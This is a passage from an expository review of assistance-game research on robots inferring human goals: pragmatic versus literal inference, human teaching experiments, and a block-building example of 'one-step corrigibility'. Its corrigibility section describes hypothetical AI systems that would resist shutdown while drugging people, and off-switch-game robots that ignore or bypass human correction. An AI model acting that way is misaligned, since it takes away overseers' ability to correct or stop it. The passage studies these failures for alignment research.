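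These are simulations, and in every one the human behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes. The comparison also changes both partners at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

### Making the calculation affordable

Solving the four equations means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem of planning a sequence of actions when something relevant is hidden, in this case the human's goal. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow. Fisac and colleagues pointed out that their solution was therefore impractical in general, though it let them use the many approximate methods for POMDPs. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered this kind of planning too slow for a robot to do while helping, so they looked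 for tasks in which one move is enough to identify the goal.

This problem is especially bad for the coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described. At each step it has to choose both an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the human an action for every goal she might have. If each partner can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, each has four possible actions. With two recipes, the human has 4² = 16 possible rules, so the coordinator has to consider 4 × 16 = 64 combinations. With six recipes, it has to consider 16,384.

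Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of this search is unnecessary. Each plan for the robot already specifies how it would respond to anything the human might do. The human also knows her own goal, so nothing is hidden from her. The planner can therefore calculate her best action for each goal directly and discard the other rules. That leaves four choices per step instead of 64 or 16,384, and the result is still optimal. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions, as they do under the Boltzmann rule.

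In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in about a third of a second. When a third ingredient was added, the new method took five seconds and the standard one failed to finish in two hours. Malik and colleagues also built their update into approximate planners and solved a game with about ten billion states. Even that game is simple, with a handful of ingredients and a list of recipes that both partners know in advance.

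They then paired each kind of human with each kind of robot in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Pedagogic humans who made no mistakes got the right meal every time with either a pragmatic robot or a literal robot that assumed a perfectly rational human, but only 75% of the time with a literal robot that expected noisy choices. Literal humans who made no mistakes succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time, whichever robot they had. In this game, the improvement came mostly from the human's teaching, whereas in the soup-or-salad case it came entirely from the robot's interpretation. How much a pragmatic robot helps seems to vary a lot from task to task.

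Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a "very preliminary" study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant had two steps to make a recipe with a virtual robot, so nobody could succeed alone. They worked with both a pragmatic robot, described as a student who expected to be taught, and a literal one, described as an observer. Across all games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was marginal (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes quickly.

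### Two buttons

The cooking game also has a case where waiting serves only as a signal. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, each partner can prepare one unit. The robot starts with the meat, which both dishes need. In the solution Malik and colleagues found, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. She would gain nothing by waiting if she were cooking alone. But the robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it infers that she wants a sandwich and prepares bread. Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld but means a sandwich here, because its meaning depends on what else she could have done.

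She could have prepared bread for the sandwich instead. If both partners took bread to mean "sandwich" and tomatoes to mean "soup", the robot would understand her just as well, and the meal would be ready just as soon, since the two remaining units are finished by the end of the second round either way. They could also take bread to mean "soup" and waiting to mean "sandwich", because after the bread both partners can prepare tomatoes in the second round. Waiting would not work as a signal for soup, since it would delay the meal by a round. Whichever of the three workable pairings of actions with meanings they use is a convention, which means that it works because both partners follow it and that another pairing would have worked too.

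Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a human can signal either of two goals by pressing one of two buttons that differ only in position. Left could mean the first goal and right the second, or the other way round. Both pairings are equilibria, and either works perfectly if the human and the robot both follow it. If they follow different pairings, the robot is wrong every time. The equations don't determine which pairing a person will use, so Fisac and colleagues look to what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. If one button were green and the other red, for example, most people would expect green to mean "go".

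This affects how to interpret the high success rates in simulation, because a planner that computes both partners' strategies together automatically gives them the same convention. A robot that meets a stranger has to guess or learn that person's convention.

Learning a shared code is possible but hard to do well, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). In their version, a human and an assistant play a short game repeatedly. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and she acts on it. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They have to develop the code through play, while every action they use to communicate also counts towards the reward. Even with six possible preferences and four actions per player, there are over a million pairs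 of strategies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed fast learning rules for both partners that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms can solve problems that most computer scientists believe are too hard for them. Their method works because the human changes her strategy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn what her actions mean, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does change. The guarantee requires the human to follow her prescribed learning rule, so it doesn't cover someone who changes her habits every few rounds.

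## Whether people act to inform, and what a robot gains by assuming it

Fisac and colleagues programmed their simulated cook to take the robot's beliefs into account. Psychologists have tested whether real people do the same, mostly by comparing how people act when someone will learn from them with how they act when no one will.

### Teaching by example

The model of teaching that Fisac and colleagues adapted comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). A teacher knows a concept and chooses examples of it, and a learner has to infer the concept from the examples:

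P_teacher(examples | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | examples)^α

P_learner(concept | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | concept) × P(concept)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strongly. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose those examples for a given concept as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the other's result, as in the kitchen example, so Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks examples at random and recalculate until the values stop changing.

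Suppose the concept is either "even numbers" or "powers of two", both equally likely, and the teacher may give one example from 2, 4 and 6. If the teacher picks a true example at random, a learner who sees a 2 is 60% sure the concept is powers of two. A teacher who knows this will give 6 more often when the concept is even numbers, because 6 rules out powers of two. A 2 then becomes stronger evidence for powers of two. At α = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used throughout, the teacher ends up giving 6 two times in three for even numbers, and a learner who sees a 2 is 75% sure of powers of two.

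The equations have another solution, in which the teacher always gives 6 for even numbers and the learner is certain after a 2. As with the two buttons, which solution people will use depends on the starting point as well as the equations, so the model has to specify a starting point.

To test the model, Shafto and colleagues had 18 students look at a rectangle on a board and mark points inside or outside it, to help someone who couldn't see it. Allowing for the size of each area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Other students played the learner. When they believed a teacher had chosen two inside points, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves didn't.

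The learners were less consistent when they had one point inside and one outside. Those who had just played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner, as the model predicts, but those who hadn't did the opposite. Some practice at teaching may help people interpret it.

In another experiment, Shafto and colleagues used 27 lines of different lengths, most of them close to the average. They asked 28 students to pick three that would teach somebody the distribution, and nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Another 84 people then saw three lines, either chosen by a teacher or selected at random, and judged which new lines belonged to the same category. The researchers told half of each group the truth about where the lines came from and told the other half the opposite.

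People who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of new ones, presumably because a teacher would have included the extremes. People who believed this but saw random lines accepted the narrowest range. Random lines tend to lie closer together, and these people treated that spacing as deliberate. A pragmatic robot makes the same mistake when it watches a literal human, because it assumes that the human chose the action to inform it.

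### Doing and showing

An action can serve as an example too. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's whole path as the example and the reward function as the concept to be taught. The recursion stops after one round, so the teacher chooses paths for an observer who assumes that nobody is teaching. In the terms used for robots, this is a pedagogic human with a literal robot.

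In their first experiment, people crossed a plain grid to one of three goals. Some just collected the reward, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would enter from a particular side, because that route would let a partner rule out the other goals sooner. They entered from that side on an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for people who just collected the reward. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

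The second experiment used coloured tiles. Reaching a yellow tile earned ten points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be a safe or dangerous colour, so there were eight possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile subtracted two points. Each point was worth two cents.

All 58 participants in the final analysis knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Half had no other task. Ho and colleagues told the other half that another person would watch their path, apply the lessons from it to a different grid, and earn points that would count towards the participants' own bonuses.

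People in the first group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. Those who were showing wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. In this task, crossing safe tiles lost no points, so people could teach and still win about as many points as the first group.

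The loops are hard to explain if a person chooses a whole path from a list. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, therefore modelled a person who plans one move at a time and receives this reward for each:

reward in the grid + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

The weight κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Stepping from one safe colour to another can keep raising the observer's belief, so it can be worth repeating. This model explained the paths significantly better than a model without teaching for seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing, but for only one when they weren't.

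The only learner in the 2016 study was a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person acts as if alone. Its estimates were still closer to the truth when it learned from people who were showing. The 2018 study added human observers, who each watched one path and judged whether each colour was safe. Ho and colleagues told half of the observers that the person on the screen was trying to teach them.

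| | Odds of a correct judgement | Confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Path came from someone who was showing | 1.5 times as high | 3.3 points higher |
| Observer believed the person was teaching | 1.14 times as high | 3.6 points higher |

Expecting to be taught raised observers' confidence about as much as real teaching did, but it improved their judgements much less. Ho and colleagues also detected no difference in this small improvement between paths that people had meant as lessons and other paths. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from watching more closely rather than from interpreting the teaching correctly.

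### When teaching has a cost

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) set up a game in which teaching could lose a player points. Players lost one point for every step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green tiles could make a player jump two squares forward instead of moving one. "Strong" green tiles did this three times in four and "weak" ones one time in four. The researchers asked 41 people to show a partner which kind they had, with 50 points depending on the partner's answer. These people jumped more often than the 39 who were only playing, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

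A person who tries to jump over a red tile presumably expects the jump to work. An observer who considers her intentions can learn from the attempt even if she lands on the tile and loses ten points, while one who only counts how often jumps succeed learns nothing extra from the risk she took. Simulated teachers took additional risky jumps only when they modeled the observer as reasoning about intentions. People also took these jumps, which suggests that they expected this kind of reasoning.

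Observers' odds of identifying the green tiles correctly more than doubled when they saw paths from people who were trying to teach. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach them had no effect this time. Ho and colleagues suggest that this information could add little because observers only had to choose between two answers.

Among children, what the observer believes can matter more. Ho and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult who was tidying up put a magnetic block down on some paper clips. Four-year-olds then played with similar blocks that weren't magnetic. The children tried harder to pick up paper clips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had said nothing.

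In these experiments, the adults who taught had a reason to teach, and the instructions drew attention to it. Kumar and Steyvers (2023) gave no such instructions in *Help me help you*, where 80 pairs of adults moved coloured blocks between rooms on a screen. One player, the principal, had a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other, the helper, could move a block or pass. Kumar and Steyvers encouraged the players to share the work but did not ask anyone to teach.

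A useful first move can fit many goals or only a few. In one layout, moving a blue block straight to room C fitted six possible goals, while moving a green block that covered a blue one fitted twelve. Principals' useful first moves tended to fit fewer goals than useful moves picked at random. They may have wanted to inform the helper, but some may have started with the uncovered blocks because those were the obvious ones to move.

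Helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns, even though they could have made a useful move, and became more active as the game went on. Kumar and Steyvers reproduced this caution with a model in which the helper is more likely to pass when the two most probable goals are close together. They did not test for pragmatic inference, in which helpers would assume that the principals were choosing informative moves.

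### Four pairings

People often act to inform when they have a reason to, and sometimes without being asked, but that doesn't mean a robot should count on it. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to interpret a pedagogic human literally or a literal human pragmatically.

They treat the four models as the first levels of a hierarchy in which each robot is the best response to the human it assumes. The pedagogic human only has to do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human would, so she doesn't have to be a perfect teacher.

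The corridor can show how the four pairings differ if the robot is allowed to ask. Suppose that opening the right door is worth 1 point and opening the wrong one costs 2. Asking the woman where she is going is worth 0.4, since she gets the right door but has to stop and answer. As before, both rooms are equally likely, and a literal human bound for the storeroom cuts through the kitchen half the time. When someone turns into the kitchen, the literal robot is only two-thirds sure of the post room, so it asks. The pragmatic robot is certain and opens the post room door. The average scores are:

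| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the order is the same in every game in which the human and the robot share one payoff, although some of the scores may be equal. The proof has three steps:

- With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to her.
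- With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one, by definition.
- With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The literal robot's scores also lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst, so its performance suffers less if its designers are wrong about whether people act to inform.

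The theorem ranks the two mistakes but does not account for how often each would happen, so it does not settle which robot to build. In the corridor, the pragmatic robot has the higher average score whenever more than half of people are pedagogic. If the penalty for opening the wrong door were 4 points instead of 2, more than 73% of people would have to be pedagogic for it to keep that advantage.

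### Real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths that people had taken across the coloured tiles in 2016. Each robot started by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely, updated its beliefs after every move, and then guessed the most probable one. The human models used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's paths best.

As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. The theorem also implies that the pragmatic robot should do better than the literal robot when people are trying to teach, but it was slightly less accurate. That difference was not statistically significant, so the fairest reading is that the pragmatic robot gained nothing from assuming that people were teaching, even when they were.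 When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in some way.

A literal robot can learn from a teacher's informative path without knowing that she is teaching, as the IRL algorithm did in 2016. A pragmatic robot can also draw conclusions from what she leaves out. If it expects her to step on every safe colour and she skips purple, it concludes that purple is dangerous. A teacher who skipped purple only because she thought two safe colours were enough would mislead it, whereas the literal robot would stay unsure about purple.

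Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people who are trying to teach sometimes act literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

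They also tried a model in which each person switches between literal and pedagogic behaviour from one move to the next. An even mixture fitted the group best, and the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when they used that mixture for everyone. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when they fitted a separate mixture to each person. Differences between people therefore reduced the robot's accuracy more than inconsistency within one person did.

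Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this cannot be the whole explanation. At 90%, the simulated pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one. Real people must also depart from the model in other ways, and the literal robot seems to handle those better too.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

The word games suggested a remedy, letting the listener consider two kinds of speaker at once. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models. The mixture predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward function.

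Their explanation is that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. They prove this with a small data set, retold here as nine trips to the two rooms. Three people went to the post room, two through the kitchen and one along the corridor. Six went to the storeroom, two along the corridor and four by a back staircase.

Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B is the same except that it wrongly sets the probability that people bound for the storeroom take the corridor at two-thirds. Model A predicts the trips better, giving all nine together four times the probability that Model B does. But under both models, going by the kitchen or the staircase reveals the destination, so only the three corridor trips require inference. If the robot starts with equal priors, Model A leaves the probabilities equal on all three. Model B gives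 the storeroom a probability of two-thirds each time, and two of the three people were going there. As a result, Model B gives the true destinations a joint probability of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% under Model A.

The worse predictor leads the robot to better conclusions here because two errors partly cancel out. The robot starts with equal priors although most trips were to the storeroom, and Model B happens to shift its beliefs towards the storeroom. When a robot has several faulty assumptions, correcting one can therefore make its conclusions worse. Designers who learn the human model from recorded behaviour, as the makers of an assistant for the game Minecraft did, also have to check more than how well the model predicts.

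Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem throughout inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An algorithm observes what people do but not what they want, so errors in its model of people can lead it to infer the wrong goals. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the algorithm assumes she knew it was closed, it may infer that she wanted a walk.

Observing a person for longer doesn't necessarily make the inference more accurate. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One algorithm assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. A rational person who cared about the paper would have written it on the first day, so each day she waited counted as evidence that she didn't care. After six days, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to her not caring. When she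 finally did the work, it treated the whole episode as noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A second algorithm, which allowed for the possibility that she procrastinates, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

The wrong model can also predict behaviour very well. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An algorithm that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A more accurate model of her plan could easily predict fewer days correctly if it got a few details wrong.

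Pragmatic inference adds assumptions about what the person knows about the robot and its beliefs. The people showing the coloured tiles knew that somebody would learn from them, and could assume that the learner knew nothing about the colours. But a woman carrying a heavy box may not have noticed the robot.

### Teaching a robot that responds

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could make robots easier to teach instead of more pragmatic, and that simpler robots might be easier to teach. People can also become better teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found in simulation that demonstrations can all complete a task and still teach it badly. Differences in path, timing or the angle of contact reduced the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average. They used these findings to design augmented-reality guidance, which they tested with 20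 novices. Robots taught by trained novices had a success rate 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks, and 55 points higher at a longer task, than robots taught by untrained novices. The trained novices still taught better after the guidance was removed.

The teachers in the coloured-tile recordings could not learn in this way, because they never saw how anyone responded. They also believed they were teaching another person, who might not notice the same things as a robot. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports that, in a cooperative teaching game, demonstrations suffered less than language when teacher and learner perceived a scene differently, but tended to convey less nuance.

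*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) points out that when people record their demonstrations in advance, the teaching is over before the robot starts to learn. Someone working beside a robot can watch what it does and change how she teaches. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) classifies the ways people say they would teach a robot, which include praise and corrections as well as demonstrations. People may also hold back on purpose, to let the robot become more independent or to find out what it has learned. A robot that took this silence for approval would be wrong, and its designers could not have foreseen the mistake from the recordings.

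Interaction could favour either the pragmatic or the literal robot. A pragmatic robot's mistakes matter less if the person can correct them straight away, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots respond better to human cues. But a literal robot that visibly hesitates might prompt the person to teach more clearly. The people in Malik and colleagues' cooking study played with robots that responded to them, but had only one move left after seeing what the robot had done.

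## A block-building robot that identifies the goal from one move

Milli and Dragan give designers a reason to prefer the literal robot when they don't know whether people will choose actions to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue for the pragmatic robot. They use an example small enough to check by hand to argue that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, however carefully the person acts, whereas a pragmatic robot can change course after a single move.

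A human and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each partner adds one more, either at the side or on top. The human goes first, and the robot sees where she puts her block before placing its own. She wants one of two shapes, and only she knows which. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape L needs one at the side and one on top. The pair earns a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

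| Human's block, then robot's block | Score if she wants A | Score if she wants L |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

A literal human who wants A puts her block at the side, because a block on top would be wrong. If she wants L, one block has to go in each place and she has no reason to start with either, so she chooses the side half the time. Suppose the robot's prior for A is b. After a side move, Bayes' rule gives the literal robot this belief:

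P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a ceiling because the belief gets no higher even if the human never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.4/1.2, or one third.

With that belief, the robot expects 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 points from a block at the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 from a block on top, so it puts its block on top and completes L. If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted L and would have completed it with a block at the side. The robot therefore builds L whichever move she makes, and a person who wants A cannot get it. The same happens for any prior on A below one third.

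The same limit applies in the corridor, where the post room corresponds to A and the turn into the kitchen to the side move. Starting from even odds, the literal colleague could never become more than two-thirds sure that the post room is the destination.

When an action suits both the person's real goal and a rival goal, the number of equally good actions each goal allows limits how much the action can raise the odds of the real goal. If the real goal allows k such actions and the rival allows m, the action can multiply those odds by at most m/k. Here A allows one good move and L allows two, so a side move can at most double the odds of A, from 1:4 to 1:2.

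The ceiling therefore depends on how the robot counts near-copies, just as the colleague's estimate depended on how she counted the two ways past the kitchen. If the robot treated two ways of turning the top block as separate moves, the ceiling would rise from 33% to 43%. People don't seem to count near-copies separately. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When another group had one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left. The Boltzmann rule, which counts all four paths separately, predicted 23%. Treating all the ways of putting a block on top as one action is therefore closer to how people choose, though not exactly right.

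### Reasoning in levels

The literal robot gets stuck because it assumes that the human is ignoring it. But Fisac and colleagues pointed out that if each partner considers the other, the robot needs beliefs about the human's goal, she needs beliefs about the robot's beliefs, the robot needs beliefs about those, and so on without end. For their simulated kitchen, the researchers looked for an equilibrium. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead start with a human who ignores the robot and work up a few steps, an approach economists call level-k reasoning.

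*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) explains the idea with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, with an average of 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, but the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. Models of this kind often predict people's first response to a game better than equilibrium does, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012).

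In the robot version, each player assumes the partner is exactly one level below, from the pragmatic robot (R3) down to the literal human (H0). Camerer and colleagues prefer a model in which players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The robot version's level numbers aren't on the same scale as the 1.5 steps, because the lowest player in the number contest picks at random, whereas H0 already plans sensibly towards her goal.

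The pedagogic human works out how the literal robot would respond to each of her moves. At a prior of 0.2, a literal robot that always chose its best response would build L whichever move she made. She would score 0 if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted L, so she would have no reason to prefer either move, and therefore no way to signal her goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this tie by having her imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. It follows the Boltzmann rule with its own rationality coefficient, β_R. With β_R at 1, their formulas imply that it would put its block at the side 34% of the time after a side move and 88% of the time after a top move. Her expected scores are then:

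| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational pedagogic human always chooses the side if she wants A, because there is some chance that the robot will add a second block there. If she wants L, she always chooses the top, because the literal robot is then certain of her goal and makes fewer mistakes.

The pragmatic robot expects this, so when it sees a side move, it reasons that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted L. The likelihood of the side move is 1 under A and 0 under L, so the robot's belief in A becomes 1 for any nonzero prior.

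### How rational she has to be

The robot can be completely certain only if the human never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that her choices follow the Boltzmann rule, while β_R stays at 1 and the prior at 0.2. After a side move, the pragmatic robot assigns A a probability of 31% if her β is 1, 53% if it is 3, 71% if it is 5, and 95% if it is 10. It starts building A when this probability passes one half, which happens when her β is about 2.7.

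That threshold depends heavily on the mistakes she expects from the literal robot:

| β_R of the literal robot she imagines | β she needs before the pragmatic robot will build A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | about 550 |

A nearly random robot hardly responds to her move, so she has little reason to avoid the side if she wants L. A very consistent robot builds L almost regardless of her move, so her two moves lead to almost the same score. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the difference between the two scores shrinks exponentially as β_R grows, so her own rationality has to grow exponentially to compensate. If the prior is at least a third, this second difficulty disappears, because even a literal robot no longer builds L almost regardless of her move.

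When she plays with the pragmatic robot, the literal one exists only in the model of what she is thinking. The designer chooses the literal robot's β_R and can pick 1 because it works well, but a real person might imagine a much more predictable robot, or none at all.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

The general theorem applies to what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. A game is action-separable, in a given state and for a given prior, if it meets two conditions:

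- Every possible goal has at least one best move for the pedagogic human, and no move is best for two goals.
- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these moves, a robot that knew the goal could still achieve the highest score possible for it.

Under these conditions, a perfectly rational pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot that interprets her move are an optimal pair. Her move reveals her goal, so the robot can then act as if it had been told. Because the move doesn't lower their score, they score as much as if the robot had known the goal all along, and no pair can do better. Since they share the same score, neither could improve it by changing strategy alone.

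The task can continue for many more steps, but once the robot knows the goal, the rest is ordinary planning. The algorithm checks the two conditions and finds the strategies in time proportional to the product of three numbers, which are the number of goals, the number of actions the person can take, and the number the robot can take. The block task has two of each, so there are eight combinations.

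This speed is consistent with the hardness result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues because that result covers assistance games in general, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac restrict the games. The hardness result holds even when a single planner chooses both partners' strategies, so the difficulty doesn't come only from getting two partners to agree.

The restriction excludes several games from earlier sections, though not the corridor, where someone going to the storeroom loses nothing by walking past the kitchen. It excludes the game of paperclips and staples because the woman who valued the two almost equally had to give up 0.04 points to tell the robot so. It also excludes a cooking game with six recipes and four actions, because each recipe would need its own move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when one move is best for several goals and so only narrows down the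 possibilities.

The block task also avoids the ambiguity of the two-button task, where pressing the left button could signal either goal. Placing a block on top can't usefully signal goal A, because it would spoil A. Only one pairing of moves with goals gets the full score, so the partners don't need to agree on it beforehand.

They can still get stuck, because the literal human and the literal robot are also in equilibrium at a prior of 0.2. The robot builds L even if the human starts signalling. If only the robot changes, and starts to interpret side moves as signals, it will usually be wrong, because most people who make those moves want L. The reasoning moves from this worse equilibrium to the better one because the imagined robot makes small errors.

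### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic robot one-step corrigible because a single move by the human is enough to make it build what she wants, whatever it believed before. In this sense the literal robot is incorrigible at a prior of 0.2, because nothing she can do with her block changes the shape it builds, even though it doesn't resist her. *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski's 2026 undergraduate thesis on the same idea, describes the pragmatic robot as "corrigible by design".

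The word "corrigibility" usually covers much more. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for AI systems that tolerate or assist people's attempts to switch them off or alter them. Such a system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they are broken, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds. The human corrects the block robot by making an ordinary move in the task, not by trying to switch it off or reprogram it. The robot goes along with her because it shares her reward and has worked out which shape she wants.

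Soares and colleagues also explained why uncertainty about the goal isn't enough. In their example, programmers build a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if it does something alarming. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The programmers can influence what it learns, but not the rule that determines what it learns from.

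The block robot has a harmless version of this problem. If the human wanted both remaining blocks on top, which is neither A nor L, she couldn't communicate that to the robot with any move. She also couldn't use a move to tell it that she isn't signalling.

Earlier results about corrigibility in assistance games also depended on narrow assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines the off-switch game, in which a robot can propose an action and let a human switch it off before it acts. A robot that is unsure whether she wants the action will let her decide if the game lasts one round, she is rational, and asking her has no downside. Each condition matters. For example, if she mistakenly tells the robot to switch off one time in ten, a robot that knows this may sometimes ignore her. If asking takes up her time, the robot will sometimes act without asking. The block theorem needs similar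 conditions: a fully rational human, signals that have no downside, and a single decisive move.

A designer could instead build deference into the robot's reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits an agent's reward into five parts, including deference to people and keeping the off switch accessible, and ranks them so that a gain on the task can't outweigh the others. The block robot has no such reward and yields to the human only because of what it concludes from her move.

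### The price when she isn't signalling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's answer to the charge that pragmatic robots are fragile is that they respond better to what people do. The reward table makes it possible to test this by scoring all four pairings, a calculation that goes beyond the paper. Suppose that one person in five wants A, that the robots' prior is therefore 0.2, and that everyone acts exactly as their model says. The average scores are:

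| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds L, so it scores 2 with the 80% of people who want L and 0 with the rest, whether or not they signal. The pragmatic robot always builds what a pedagogic human wants. With literal humans, it scores 2 when they want A, but half of those who want L put their block at the side. The robot takes this for a request for A and adds a second block there, which scores 0. It therefore averages 1 point with literal humans who want L, and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points with literal humans overall.

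The order matches the one that Milli and Dragan proved for all such games. The pragmatic robot lets a person who wants A correct it, but this leads to a worse result for a person who wants L if she doesn't know that the robot treats her move as a signal.

For any prior b below a third, the literal pair averages 2(1 − b) points per game, and the pragmatic robot with a literal human averages 1 + b. The pragmatic robot therefore scores 2b points more per game than the literal robot when people signal, and 1 − 3b fewer when they don't. The table shows how common signalling has to be for the pragmatic robot to score higher on average.

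| Prior for A | Gain if people signal | Loss if they don't | Share of people who must signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |

When the prior probability of the person's goal is above a third, the two robots make the same moves, so it doesn't matter which one the designer builds. The pragmatic inference changes the robot's moves only when the person probably wants something else. The less likely her goal seemed before she moved, the more the robot relies on her having meant the move as a signal.

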